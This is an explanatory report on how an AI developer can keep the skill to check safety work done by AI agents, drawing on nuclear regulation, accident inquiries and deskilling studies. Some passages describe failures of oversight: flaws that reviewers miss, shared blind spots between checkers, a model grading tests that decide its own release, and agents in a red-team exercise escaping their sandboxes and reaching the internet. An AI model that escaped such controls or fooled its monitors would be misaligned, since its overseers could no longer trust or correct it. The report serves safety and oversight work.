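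Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect flaws of this sort. Training rewards a model for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people fail to spot. Models also make mistakes that a human researcher probably would not. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who reads only the results would have no reason to look at file names.

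Good writing is a poor guide to whether an output is sound. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that academic reviewers used to treat clear, thorough text as a sign of careful work, but that AI now supplies such text on demand. He recommends that reviewers largely disregard the writing. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' dense, heavily hedged prose made the reviewers wary, but reviewers shouldn't count on AI systems continuing to write badly. Someone who checks an automated evaluation should start with the code, the data and the original conversations, and read the summary afterwards.

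The developer can estimate d, the share of flaws its readers notice, by planting some. If a reader finds 10 of 20 planted flaws, d is around one half, but with so few flaws the true figure could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them.

Checking a random sample suits large amounts of similar work, such as thousands of grades. But when a release decision depends directly on a handful of results, someone competent should read all of them, not just a sample.

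### Checkers that share a blind spot

A second checker helps less the more its blind spots overlap with the first one's. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of flaws and both review 1,000 flawed outputs. The first misses 100. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of these and leaves 10, or 1% of the total. If both have exactly the same blind spot, the second catches none of the 100, and 10% of the flaws still get through. If half of the first checker's misses lie in a shared blind spot, at least 50 remain.

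This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would not help. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) warn that this problem, which they know from other equipment, could also affect an AI system installed at several reactors. They expect the industry's usual remedies, such as diversity and separation of safeguards, to remain useful for AI.

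In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. If the model consistently misses some kind of cheating, the true rate may be higher than the reported 2.4%. The tests on unseen data and larger models are better evidence that the methods work, because they do not depend on the monitor catching every case of cheating.

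Buying the second checker from another company may not make it independent. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared reviews of 82 scientific papers by people and by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, which may have increased the overlap by steering them towards the most obvious ones. The comparison also covers only what reviewers noticed, whereas a safety team needs to know what they missed. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that models from different companies give independent opinions.

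A developer can measure how much two checkers' misses overlap by giving both the same 200 planted flaws and counting the ones that both miss. If each checker misses 20 and their misses are independent, both would miss about 2 of the same flaws. If both miss 12 of the same flaws, the second checker adds much less than its own score suggests, and reading those 12 cases may show why.

Combining checks that work in different ways is more promising. A program can confirm that the agent used the right model version, a person can read the conversations, and a rerun can show whether the result repeats. Human reviewers are not fully independent of one another either, since those from the same field often share assumptions, but a person and a script that compares version numbers are unlikely to make a mistake for the same reason.

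### When AI reviewers help

There is still a good case for AI reviewers. They can look at everything, including supplementary files and code that busy people skip, and they don't get tired. AAAI, another large AI conference, had an AI system review all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track for 2026. Human review is also less reliable than it may look. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

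The best evidence on quality comes from Kim and colleagues. They had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms by human and AI reviewers, without looking at the overall verdicts. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

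The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. They often misunderstood the methods of a specialised field, lost track of material spread over several files, or exaggerated minor problems. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should work alongside human ones. The reviewed papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences, so the scores may not carry over to alignment research, where fewer results have an agreed standard of correctness.

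*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes AAAI's trial of AI reviews and reports a survey of authors and reviewers. Of those who responded, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But 49.4% thought the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers identified serious problems in the agents' drafts, but their reviews did little good. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but they listed the most serious flaws among many small ones, and the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting the early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight. The agents' own reviewing tool rejected every draft in about fifteen rounds of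 revision. Both papers were poor, so it is unclear whether that tool would also have rejected good ones.

An AI reviewer is therefore most useful to a developer under these conditions:

- Staff have tested it on both sound and flawed examples of the same kind of work, and know how often it misses flaws and raises false alarms.
- It can examine the code, data and original conversations as well as the report.
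- Staff have measured how far its blind spots overlap with those of the system that did the work.
- A competent employee decides which objections are serious, and the agent cannot close an objection by rewording its report.
- People continue to read a random sample of what the reviewer passed.

The last condition is the easiest to drop when a deadline approaches, because a reviewer that has passed everything for six months seems to need no checking. But if people stop reading the work it passes, the developer loses its main way of noticing that the reviewer has gotten worse, for instance after a model change.

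### Accepting the work

How much checking is enough depends on what would happen if the work were wrong. The three regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much they do without people. Where a failure could seriously affect safety, the regulators' approach depends on whether people have time to verify the system's output before anyone acts on it. If they do, the system needs a robust process of verification. Otherwise, it must either work properly or have other, more dependable systems to limit the damage.

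Applied to an AI developer, by inference, the scheme might look like this:

| Work done by the AI system | If it is wrong | Can people check it first? | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that draws charts for internal use | Little effect, easy to correct | Yes | Ordinary software tests |
| Grades for a test of dangerous capabilities | The release decision may rest on a wrong score | Yes | People grade a random sample without seeing the AI system's grades |
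| A new alignment method | The model may become worse in ways nobody measured | Yes | A rerun, unseen tests and an employee who can explain why the method should work |
| Live monitoring that stops other agents | Harm may happen before anyone notices | Often not | A separate safeguard, such as a sealed network |
| An overall estimate of a model's risk | The developer may release an unsafe model | Yes, but it is hard to judge | People make the estimate; AI systems may collect evidence and raise objections |

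ONR's policy on AI supports the entry for live monitoring. If conventional measures can control a risk on their own, a nuclear company only has to show that a failure of the AI system running alongside them could not cause harm. ONR expects a much fuller explanation if the AI system performs a critical function itself. A developer that cannot explain under what conditions its monitor fails should therefore not rely on the monitor alone for safety.

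For automated work, the acceptance record should also show each model's version, instructions and tools, any changes people made during the work, the results of any rerun, and any unresolved objections. The version matters because a developer may replace a model without changing anything else. A grader that staff tested in March may miss different errors after an update in April, so staff should test it again before relying on it.

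Acceptance needs the most care when the AI system has worked on a model from its own family. In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than published methods for open models use.

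That is a striking result for 60 hours of work, but Claude Sonnet 5 had spent those hours improving the score on the same audit. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not show how well aligned the model is overall. Before accepting such a method for a real release, a developer would want results from tests that the agent could not have optimised for, and the developer's staff would have to choose those tests.

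A model should also not grade the tests that decide its own release. It may excuse the same behaviour in another copy of itself that it would excuse in its own answers, and if it were hiding something, its grades would be unreliable. Using the previous model as the grader removes the most direct conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of models helps to establish that the next is safe. If one assessment is wrong, the developer may release a flawed model and then use it to assess its successor. In each generation, people need to collect some evidence that does not come from the models.

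Reading the models' reasoning may help less with this over time, as OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### The people in charge of AI systems

The three nuclear regulators discuss the people who work with AI in part of their paper. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and the regulators had little industry experience to draw on. According to ONR, no company in Britain's civil nuclear sector was using AI for a critical safety or security function as of April 2024.

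The regulators' main concern is misplaced trust. Reactor operators can memorize the logic of a control circuit and notice when it behaves strangely. They can't do this with most modern AI systems, which show little of how they reach an answer. Some operators may second-guess everything the system does. Others may assume it is always right and stop paying attention because it usually works well, which means they are no longer an effective backup.

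The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) want companies that give a task to a machine to think as carefully about how people will supervise it as about the task itself. Training should cover how to recognise that the AI system has failed, how to correct it or take over, and how to bring it back into service, and the company should update the training as the system changes. The regulators also suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists, and having enough qualified people to cover for one another.

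The regulators add that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, so a developer cannot look up a miss rate like the 10% in the example above. It has to measure the rate on its own work, which requires staff who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

For an AI developer, a minimum qualification would mean that whoever accepts a model's grades can competently grade the same conversations by hand. An employee who had only ever approved the model's grades would have no experience of grading by hand, even after years in the job. The developer could test whether its staff meet the standard by switching off the grader for one evaluation and asking the people who normally supervise it to do the grading.

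## How organisations lose the ability to judge work done for them

An organisation can fill every intelligent customer post and still accept work that nobody there understands. The people in those posts may never have had the knowledge they need, may have lost it through lack of practice, or may have it and not use it. Accident inquiries have examined how this happens inside organisations, and studies of doctors, pilots and programmers suggest what happens to individual skill.

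### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct, in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

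The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led a two-year inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had its best chance to find these flaws between 2001 and 2005, when a safety case for the aircraft was being prepared. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

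According to the review's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, three organisations had a part in the safety case:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work.
- The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the part of the MOD that looked after the aircraft in service, was the customer. It also did the third phase.
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

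BAE Systems rushed its part. It left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, carried both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

The project team did not read the reports carefully enough to find the open hazards. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without adequate supervision. It departed from its own safety management plan and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

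The project team then had to rate the seriousness of the outstanding risks. It rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. The team made this judgement itself rather than taking it from the contractor, so the failure went beyond unread reports. Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had failed to act as an intelligent customer at any stage and had "outsourced its thinking".

Of ONR's five functions, supervision and acceptance failed most obviously, but the specification was also faulty. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an account by a specialist who worked on HSE's response to the review, explains that the task was to demonstrate from old design documents that the aircraft was safe. Nobody was required to look for ways it might be unsafe. An AI developer would make the same mistake by asking an evaluator to confirm that a model was ready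 for release.

### Why the Ministry did not notice

Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and nobody reconsidered it when a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

The MOD's logistics organisation also had a target of cutting output costs by 20% in five years, and ran over 900 cost-saving initiatives. A 1998 report had already warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and the growing demands of an old aircraft. *XV230 Chapter 13*, the review's account of these years, describes a fleet that needed more care as it aged while the MOD's system for keeping aircraft airworthy grew weaker.

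The MOD employed people who knew the aircraft well. But in his speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the operators or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped draw up its safety case, and that very few knew it existed. An AI developer could have a similar gap if the engineers who work with its agents every day never see the agents' risk report.

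Haddon-Cave went further than ONR, which allows a contractor to write a safety case if the licensee can judge it. He recommended that the armed services and their regulator write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He cited a senior railway inspector's testimony to an inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective". He also cited the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who distinguishes the skill of developing a safety case from that of challenging its assumptions and thinks the second is too often missing. Organisations that write their own safety cases may still lack people who can challenge them.

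The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). RUSI's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform* compares the review with a report by Bernard Gray, an influential opponent of keeping such work inside the MOD. Gray thought that only the private sector could provide the talent for much of defence purchasing. His argument is a serious one for AI developers too, since outside specialists may know far more than anyone a developer can hire. But it supports buying the analysis more strongly than buying the judgement about whether to accept it, because even the best supplier benefits when the customer approves its work.

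In the speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned that outsourcing can be "corrosive to in-house skills, culture and corporate memory". The Nimrod evidence supports a slightly different claim, that the customer had too little time, too little interest and the wrong person in charge. It does not establish how much the project team had once known.

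### The debris analysis before the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Managers soon learned that Boeing, a contractor, was calculating the speed, angle and energy of the impact, according to a narrative published by Spaceflight Now.

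Boeing's engineers used Crater, a mathematical model of how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Tests had validated Crater for objects of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers first estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles themselves, but the engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated the damage from small objects. They had no test data on whether it would do the same for large ones. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, away from the people with the most experience of Crater.

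The independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage, according to Spaceflight Now's list of the Board's findings. The foam had critically damaged the wing's leading edge, which is made of carbon panels rather than tiles.

The engineers knew their analysis was weak and wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. The Board's 2003 report, which NASA published, quotes an email from Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the debris team. He wrote that without better images the answers could range from acceptable to "horrible", with no way to narrow them down.

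The engineers' requests led two managers to ask the military informally about taking such pictures. The chair of the mission management team asked several colleagues whether there was a "requirement" for them. None knew of one, and she did not ask the debris team, which had requested the pictures. NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the Board obtained, the chair said nothing could be done about any damage the pictures might show.

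The Board found that managers made critical decisions about the pictures "based on little or no knowledge". Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and nobody tried to find out how good the images would be.

NASA had in-house experts, but they disagreed. A specialist in the heat-resistant tiles expected a few gouged tiles and no danger. When the chair of the mission management team asked whether foam was too light to threaten the shuttle, the head of systems integration replied "NO", explaining that debris could cause a catastrophe and that the carbon panels were among the critical areas. Managers had already relied on the tile specialist's view in deciding they did not need pictures. Later, a manager condensed the engineers' formal presentation into a short spoken briefing for the team and left out the uncertainties.

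The managers failed as intelligent customers in two ways. They did not recognise that more work was needed, and they accepted a reassuring conclusion without understanding the limits of the tool used to reach it. An AI developer would repeat the second failure if it used a grading model to judge an agent that works for days when staff had tested the model only on short conversations.

The engineers' doubts also conflicted with NASA's decision, at a review before the previous mission, to class foam loss as an accepted risk. Many of the people who now had to assess the damage had taken part in that review, and they would have had to contradict themselves to call foam loss dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern "normalisation of deviance", in which people see a fault repeatedly without a disaster and come to regard it as normal. Haddon-Cave found the same pattern in the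 Nimrod's history of fuel leaks.

### Subcontractors at Olkiluoto 3

Olkiluoto 3 is a nuclear reactor in Finland. Its owner, Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), ordered it as a complete plant from a consortium of the French company Areva and the German company Siemens. The consortium subcontracted much of the work. Construction began in 2005 and soon ran into quality problems, some of them with the concrete of the base slab and the steel liner of the reactor building.

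The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, investigated for four months in 2006. It criticised both TVO and Areva for giving subcontractors too little guidance, and concluded that the detailed design had taken more work than expected, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. KHL's *Further reactor delays* (2008) quotes STUK's finding that the consortium had "not fully complied with expectations concerning a good safety culture".

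Laaksonen (2011), then the head of STUK, added that the consortium was not used to how Finland supervises construction. STUK inspects the design of the most important components before anyone may manufacture them, and work has to stop at certain points until an inspector approves it. Laaksonen wanted buyers to state such requirements clearly in the call for tenders.

Specification and supervision failed here. Instructions had to pass from the owner to the consortium and then to companies that might never have worked on a nuclear plant. *Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks* points out that a subcontractor's work during construction can affect a plant's safety once it is operating. AI developers have similar chains of suppliers. For example, an evaluator may buy test questions from one firm and computing from another, possibly without either firm knowing what decision the result will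 affect.

In 2003, VTT, a Finnish research institute, had already used the Olkiluoto plant as a case study of how licensees maintain their core competence when they outsource. But Finland had completed its previous reactor around 1980, so few people at TVO probably had recent experience of building one. Unlike in the other two cases, inspectors found the faults years before they could hurt anyone.

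### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people lose skills they no longer use. It covers factories, power plants and aircraft in which a computer controls the process and a person watches it.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people slow and unreliable, but leave the parts they cannot automate to people. The operator's two main jobs are then to notice when the system goes wrong and to take over, and automation makes both harder.

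Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An operator who has only watched for a year may be as clumsy as a beginner, and usually has to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal operation. Knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time worked partly because their operators had once run them by hand, which the next generation of operators would not have done.

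Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. If the designer adds an alarm, someone has to notice when it fails. If the computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information than a person can, the person cannot easily check whether they are right.

Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Staff who correct an AI developer's grading model once a month may no longer recognise its errors if the model improves until it is wrong only once a year.

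In her paper, Bainbridge argues from earlier research, not an experiment of her own. She also writes about people who have to act within minutes, whereas someone reviewing an evaluation usually has days. The extra time removes some of the pressure but does not restore knowledge the reviewer has lost.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with modern AI in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 experienced Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The four centres in the study introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared the unaided examinations from the three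 months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If loss of skill caused the fall, people who had done the work for years lost that skill quickly.

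An important weakness of the study is that nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so other things may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, nearly twice as many as before, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. The last row of the table gives another reason for caution, because even with AI the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it in the earlier period. Either something besides skill had changed, or the doctors were searching less carefully even when the AI was on. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

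### Programmers learning with AI

Anthropic's randomised trial of AI help and coding skill studied how people gain a skill, not how they lose one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

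The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Engineers who let it write all the code, or relied on it to fix their errors, averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged 65% or more. These groups were small, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

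The trial measured knowledge immediately after a short session with a chat assistant. It did not test whether the gap lasts for months, or whether it would be larger with agents that do whole tasks alone. Still, the debugging result is relevant to an intelligent customer, whose job is mostly to find faults in other people's work. A developer that has junior researchers supervise agents from their first day may never produce the experts it needs.

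Both experiments tested narrower skills than judging an alignment result, and neither tested safety staff at an AI developer. The study by He and colleagues of code review at a software company measured reviewers' workload, not their skill.

### When automation preserves or improves skill

Some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

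A researcher at an AI developer who leaves the programming to agents for a year can probably still program. The ability to notice when a result looks wrong may be easier to lose, and it is the one the developer most needs to keep.

People can also learn from the tools they use. In 2016, the AI system AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AI surpassed human players. But professionals study with AI and then compete without it, and each game has a clear winner, whereas someone who reviews alignment research may wait years to find out whether a judgement was right.

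The design of an AI tool also affects how much its users learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers did 127% better during practice, and about as well in the exam as students without AI.

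Automation may also free experts for harder work. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but were weak at judgement. A researcher who no longer has to repair crashed machines could therefore spend that time questioning the method. This benefits the developer only if managers leave the time free. If they double the number of experiments instead, the researcher will have less time to think about each one.

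### Warning signs that a manager can observe

The accidents and studies suggest several signs that an AI developer could look for:

| Sign | How to observe it | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accept reports without asking questions | Count the questions, corrections and refusals in the acceptance records | The supplier's work is very good |
| The person who signed cannot name the unresolved problems | Ask, without the report on the table | The report is old and someone else now looks after it |
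| Caveats disappear on the way to the executives | Compare the evaluator's report with the slide that the executives saw | The caveats did not affect this decision |
| Requests for more evidence get no answer | Follow five requests from the person who made them to the decision | Someone refused for a good reason but did not record it |
| People who know the system have never heard of its safety report | Ask the engineers who use the model every day | The report covers a different model |
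| Staff explain away the same anomaly each time | List anomalies by type and see who last investigated each one | An earlier investigation did settle the matter |
| Staff have not done the work unaided for months | Check the work logs | They practise in another team |
| Reviewers find fewer flaws without the AI system | Test them regularly on work with known flaws | The latest test was harder |

No single sign proves that the developer has lost the ability to judge work done for it. Inquiries investigate organisations that had an accident, so their findings don't show how many others behaved the same way and had none. The signs are mainly useful for deciding where to look more closely.

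Managers should also avoid turning the counts into targets. Reviewers who must ask five questions about every report will ask five whether or not they have understood it. Haddon-Cave criticised safety audits for examining the process instead of the substance. A better check is to have another expert review one accepted report from the beginning.

An unanswered warning, like the one at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, is the sign that deserves the quickest response. It means that someone in the organisation can still notice a problem, but the organisation is failing to use that ability.

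### Unaided work, planted errors and rotation

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. Safety staff at an AI developer can practise more easily, since grading a conversation by hand endangers nobody. They could grade a batch each month before seeing the AI system's grades, then discuss the differences, because practice without feedback can reinforce a mistake. The practice should include the kind of judgement that the pilots found hard, such as deciding whether a strange result comes from the model or from a broken test.

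The Polish study is a reason to record unaided results from the start, because a developer that begins measuring after two years of automation will have no earlier results for comparison. Small teams will struggle to detect small changes. Even for a large fall, from finding 80% of planted flaws to finding 60%, a developer would need about 80 planted flaws in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. With ten flaws per quarterly test, that would take two years of testing before automation and two years after it.

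Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005) had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people maintain their detection rate when targets became rare again. Many airports now insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays their staff check.

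This is fairly good evidence that planted errors help with visual search, but reading a research report is a different task. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who practises on wrong version numbers will get better at finding those, but the dangerous flaw may be an assumption that the whole team shares. Outside evaluators could plant errors that the developer's staff would not think of. Whoever plants the errors must keep a list and remove every one before anyone relies on the work.

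Less direct evidence supports rotation, although the Columbia accident illustrates both its value and its risk. The people who assessed the foam strike had earlier helped to accept foam loss, and a newcomer would have had no earlier decision to defend. But Boeing had also just moved the debris analysis to a less experienced group. A developer could get most of the benefit by rotating one reviewer at a time, with a few months of overlap. The newcomer should read the old acceptance decisions during the overlap, while the people who made them are still there to explain them.

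## Judging whether a substitution reduces safety capability

By the time a developer sees the warning signs of lost skill, some of the skill has already gone. Before giving safety work to a contractor or an AI system, the developer should ask whether the change would leave it less able to keep its models safe. British nuclear licensees face a similar question whenever they reorganise, and they use an established method to decide how closely to examine each change.

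### Classifying a change

Licence Condition 36 requires licensees to classify organisational changes by their significance for safety. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for inspectors, sets the default assumption that every post and every change could affect safety management unless the licensee can demonstrate otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the manager who wants the change. Without such a rule, the burden tends to fall on whoever objects, and a researcher uneasy about a new automated grader may struggle to prove that it will do harm.

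The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's examples of changes to assess include large-scale outsourcing (even of posts outside the nuclear baseline), any change to intelligent customer capabilities, and new IT systems or ways of working that alter the competence a post requires. An AI system that took over grading safety evaluations would fit the third example and probably the second.

ONR doesn't normally require licensees to assess the like-for-like replacement of one post holder by another, because they check the newcomer's competence under a separate licence condition. An AI developer replacing a model with a new version can't rely on the same reasoning if nobody has tested the new version on the job.

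The licensee then asks how much damage the change could do if badly planned or carried out. ONR does not let the licensee count planned mitigation at this stage. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to monitor its internal agents and promises that people will check a sample of the records each week. The developer should classify the change as if nobody will do the checks, because a busy team may drop them. Otherwise a manager could avoid close scrutiny of a risky change by writing a reassuring plan.

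ONR gives four illustrative categories. The last column applies them to AI developers by inference:

| Category | Possible effect on nuclear safety | What ONR expects before the change | Comparable change at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction, for example from large-scale outsourcing of a safety function | ONR's formal agreement | Agents take over most of the evaluation team's work |
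| 2 | Significant reduction, for example from a large cut to a team with a safety role | Written notice of at least 20 working days, during which ONR can call the change in for review | The team that investigates monitoring alerts loses half its staff |
| 3 | Minor reduction, for example from a small cut to a team | An entry in a register that inspectors sample | One of eight people who grade test conversations leaves and an AI system takes over their share |
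| 4 | Negligible or none | An entry in the same register | An AI system formats finished reports |

A borderline change goes into the higher category. ONR also wants someone independent to challenge the classification, and the person who proposed the change should not prejudge it. An AI developer has no regulator that must agree to its Category 1 changes, so its board, or a board safety committee, would have to approve them instead. Whoever checks the category should not have a budget that benefits from the change.

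In Human Factors 101's *Organisational change*, a former HSE inspector suggests that senior managers ask what would happen to safety if they managed a change badly, and how they would find out before a major incident. The second question is especially hard for an AI developer to answer, because a faulty evaluation can give the same reassuring result as a sound one.

The category determines only how much scrutiny a change gets. A Category 1 change may improve safety, and a developer needs a further test to tell whether it does.

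### Salami slicing

A company can avoid scrutiny, deliberately or not, by dividing one large change into many small ones and assessing each separately. The nuclear industry calls this "salami slicing". ONR tells inspectors to look out for it and for simultaneous changes whose effects add up. A licensee can still make a large change in stages, but ONR expects an overarching proposal that assesses the combined risk and how the stages depend on one another.

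Esso had made several such changes at its Longford gas plant in Australia before an explosion and fires killed two people there in 1998. According to Human Factors 101, Esso moved experienced engineers from the plant to Melbourne in 1992. In 1993 it gave operators more responsibility, while there were fewer supervisors and they spent less time on the plant. It also left management vacancies unfilled. A Royal Commission found that Esso had made these changes without the risk assessment that its own safety management system required. The Commission thought it hard to tell how much this omission contributed to the accident, but said that an assessment might have revealed important weaknesses in the operators' knowledge.

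Gradual automation is prone to salami slicing for several reasons. A team may add an AI grader as a software update, which nobody thinks of as an organisational change. When a colleague leaves and agents can cover the work, managers can leave the post empty without deciding to cut the team. Different managers may control the software, hiring and evaluation schedule, so none of them sees the whole change. As the models improve, staff may also hand over more work with each version without asking anyone.

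Each step can also look harmless because people compare it with the previous one. Suppose the share of evaluations that people read in full falls by a quarter every three months. It goes from 100% to 75%, then to 56%, and reaches 10% after two years, even though no manager approved a 90% cut. The decline in human code review that He and colleagues studied was a milder version of this.

ONR expects licensees to keep a register of changes and to review their cumulative effect regularly. It also wants them to update the nuclear baseline after each change. This keeps the baseline accurate, but anyone who looks only at the latest version could miss a slow decline. An AI developer should therefore keep a dated copy of its baseline from before it automated any safety work, and compare every proposal with both that copy and the current baseline. It could also set a limit in advance, for example by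 requiring that once the changes to one team add up to a quarter of its staff or a quarter of its reading, the next change triggers a Category 1 assessment of the whole series.

### Three views of capability

People who agree on the facts of a substitution can still disagree about whether it reduced safety capability, because they define "safety capability" differently.

On the **output view**, a developer's safety capability is the safety work that gets done, so more and better work is a gain whether staff, contractors or automated systems do it. Evaluations are meant to find dangers before they hurt someone, and a test that nobody had time to run can't do that. A small team that perfectly understands its 40 tests could still release a dangerous model because only a 41st test would have found the danger.

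Good evidence supports this view. When OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments in autumn 2026, the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had included a fix for the underlying bug since February, before anyone knew that the bug created a security vulnerability, but no new version had been released. OpenAI would have been less safe if it had kept its agents off this work to preserve a job for people.

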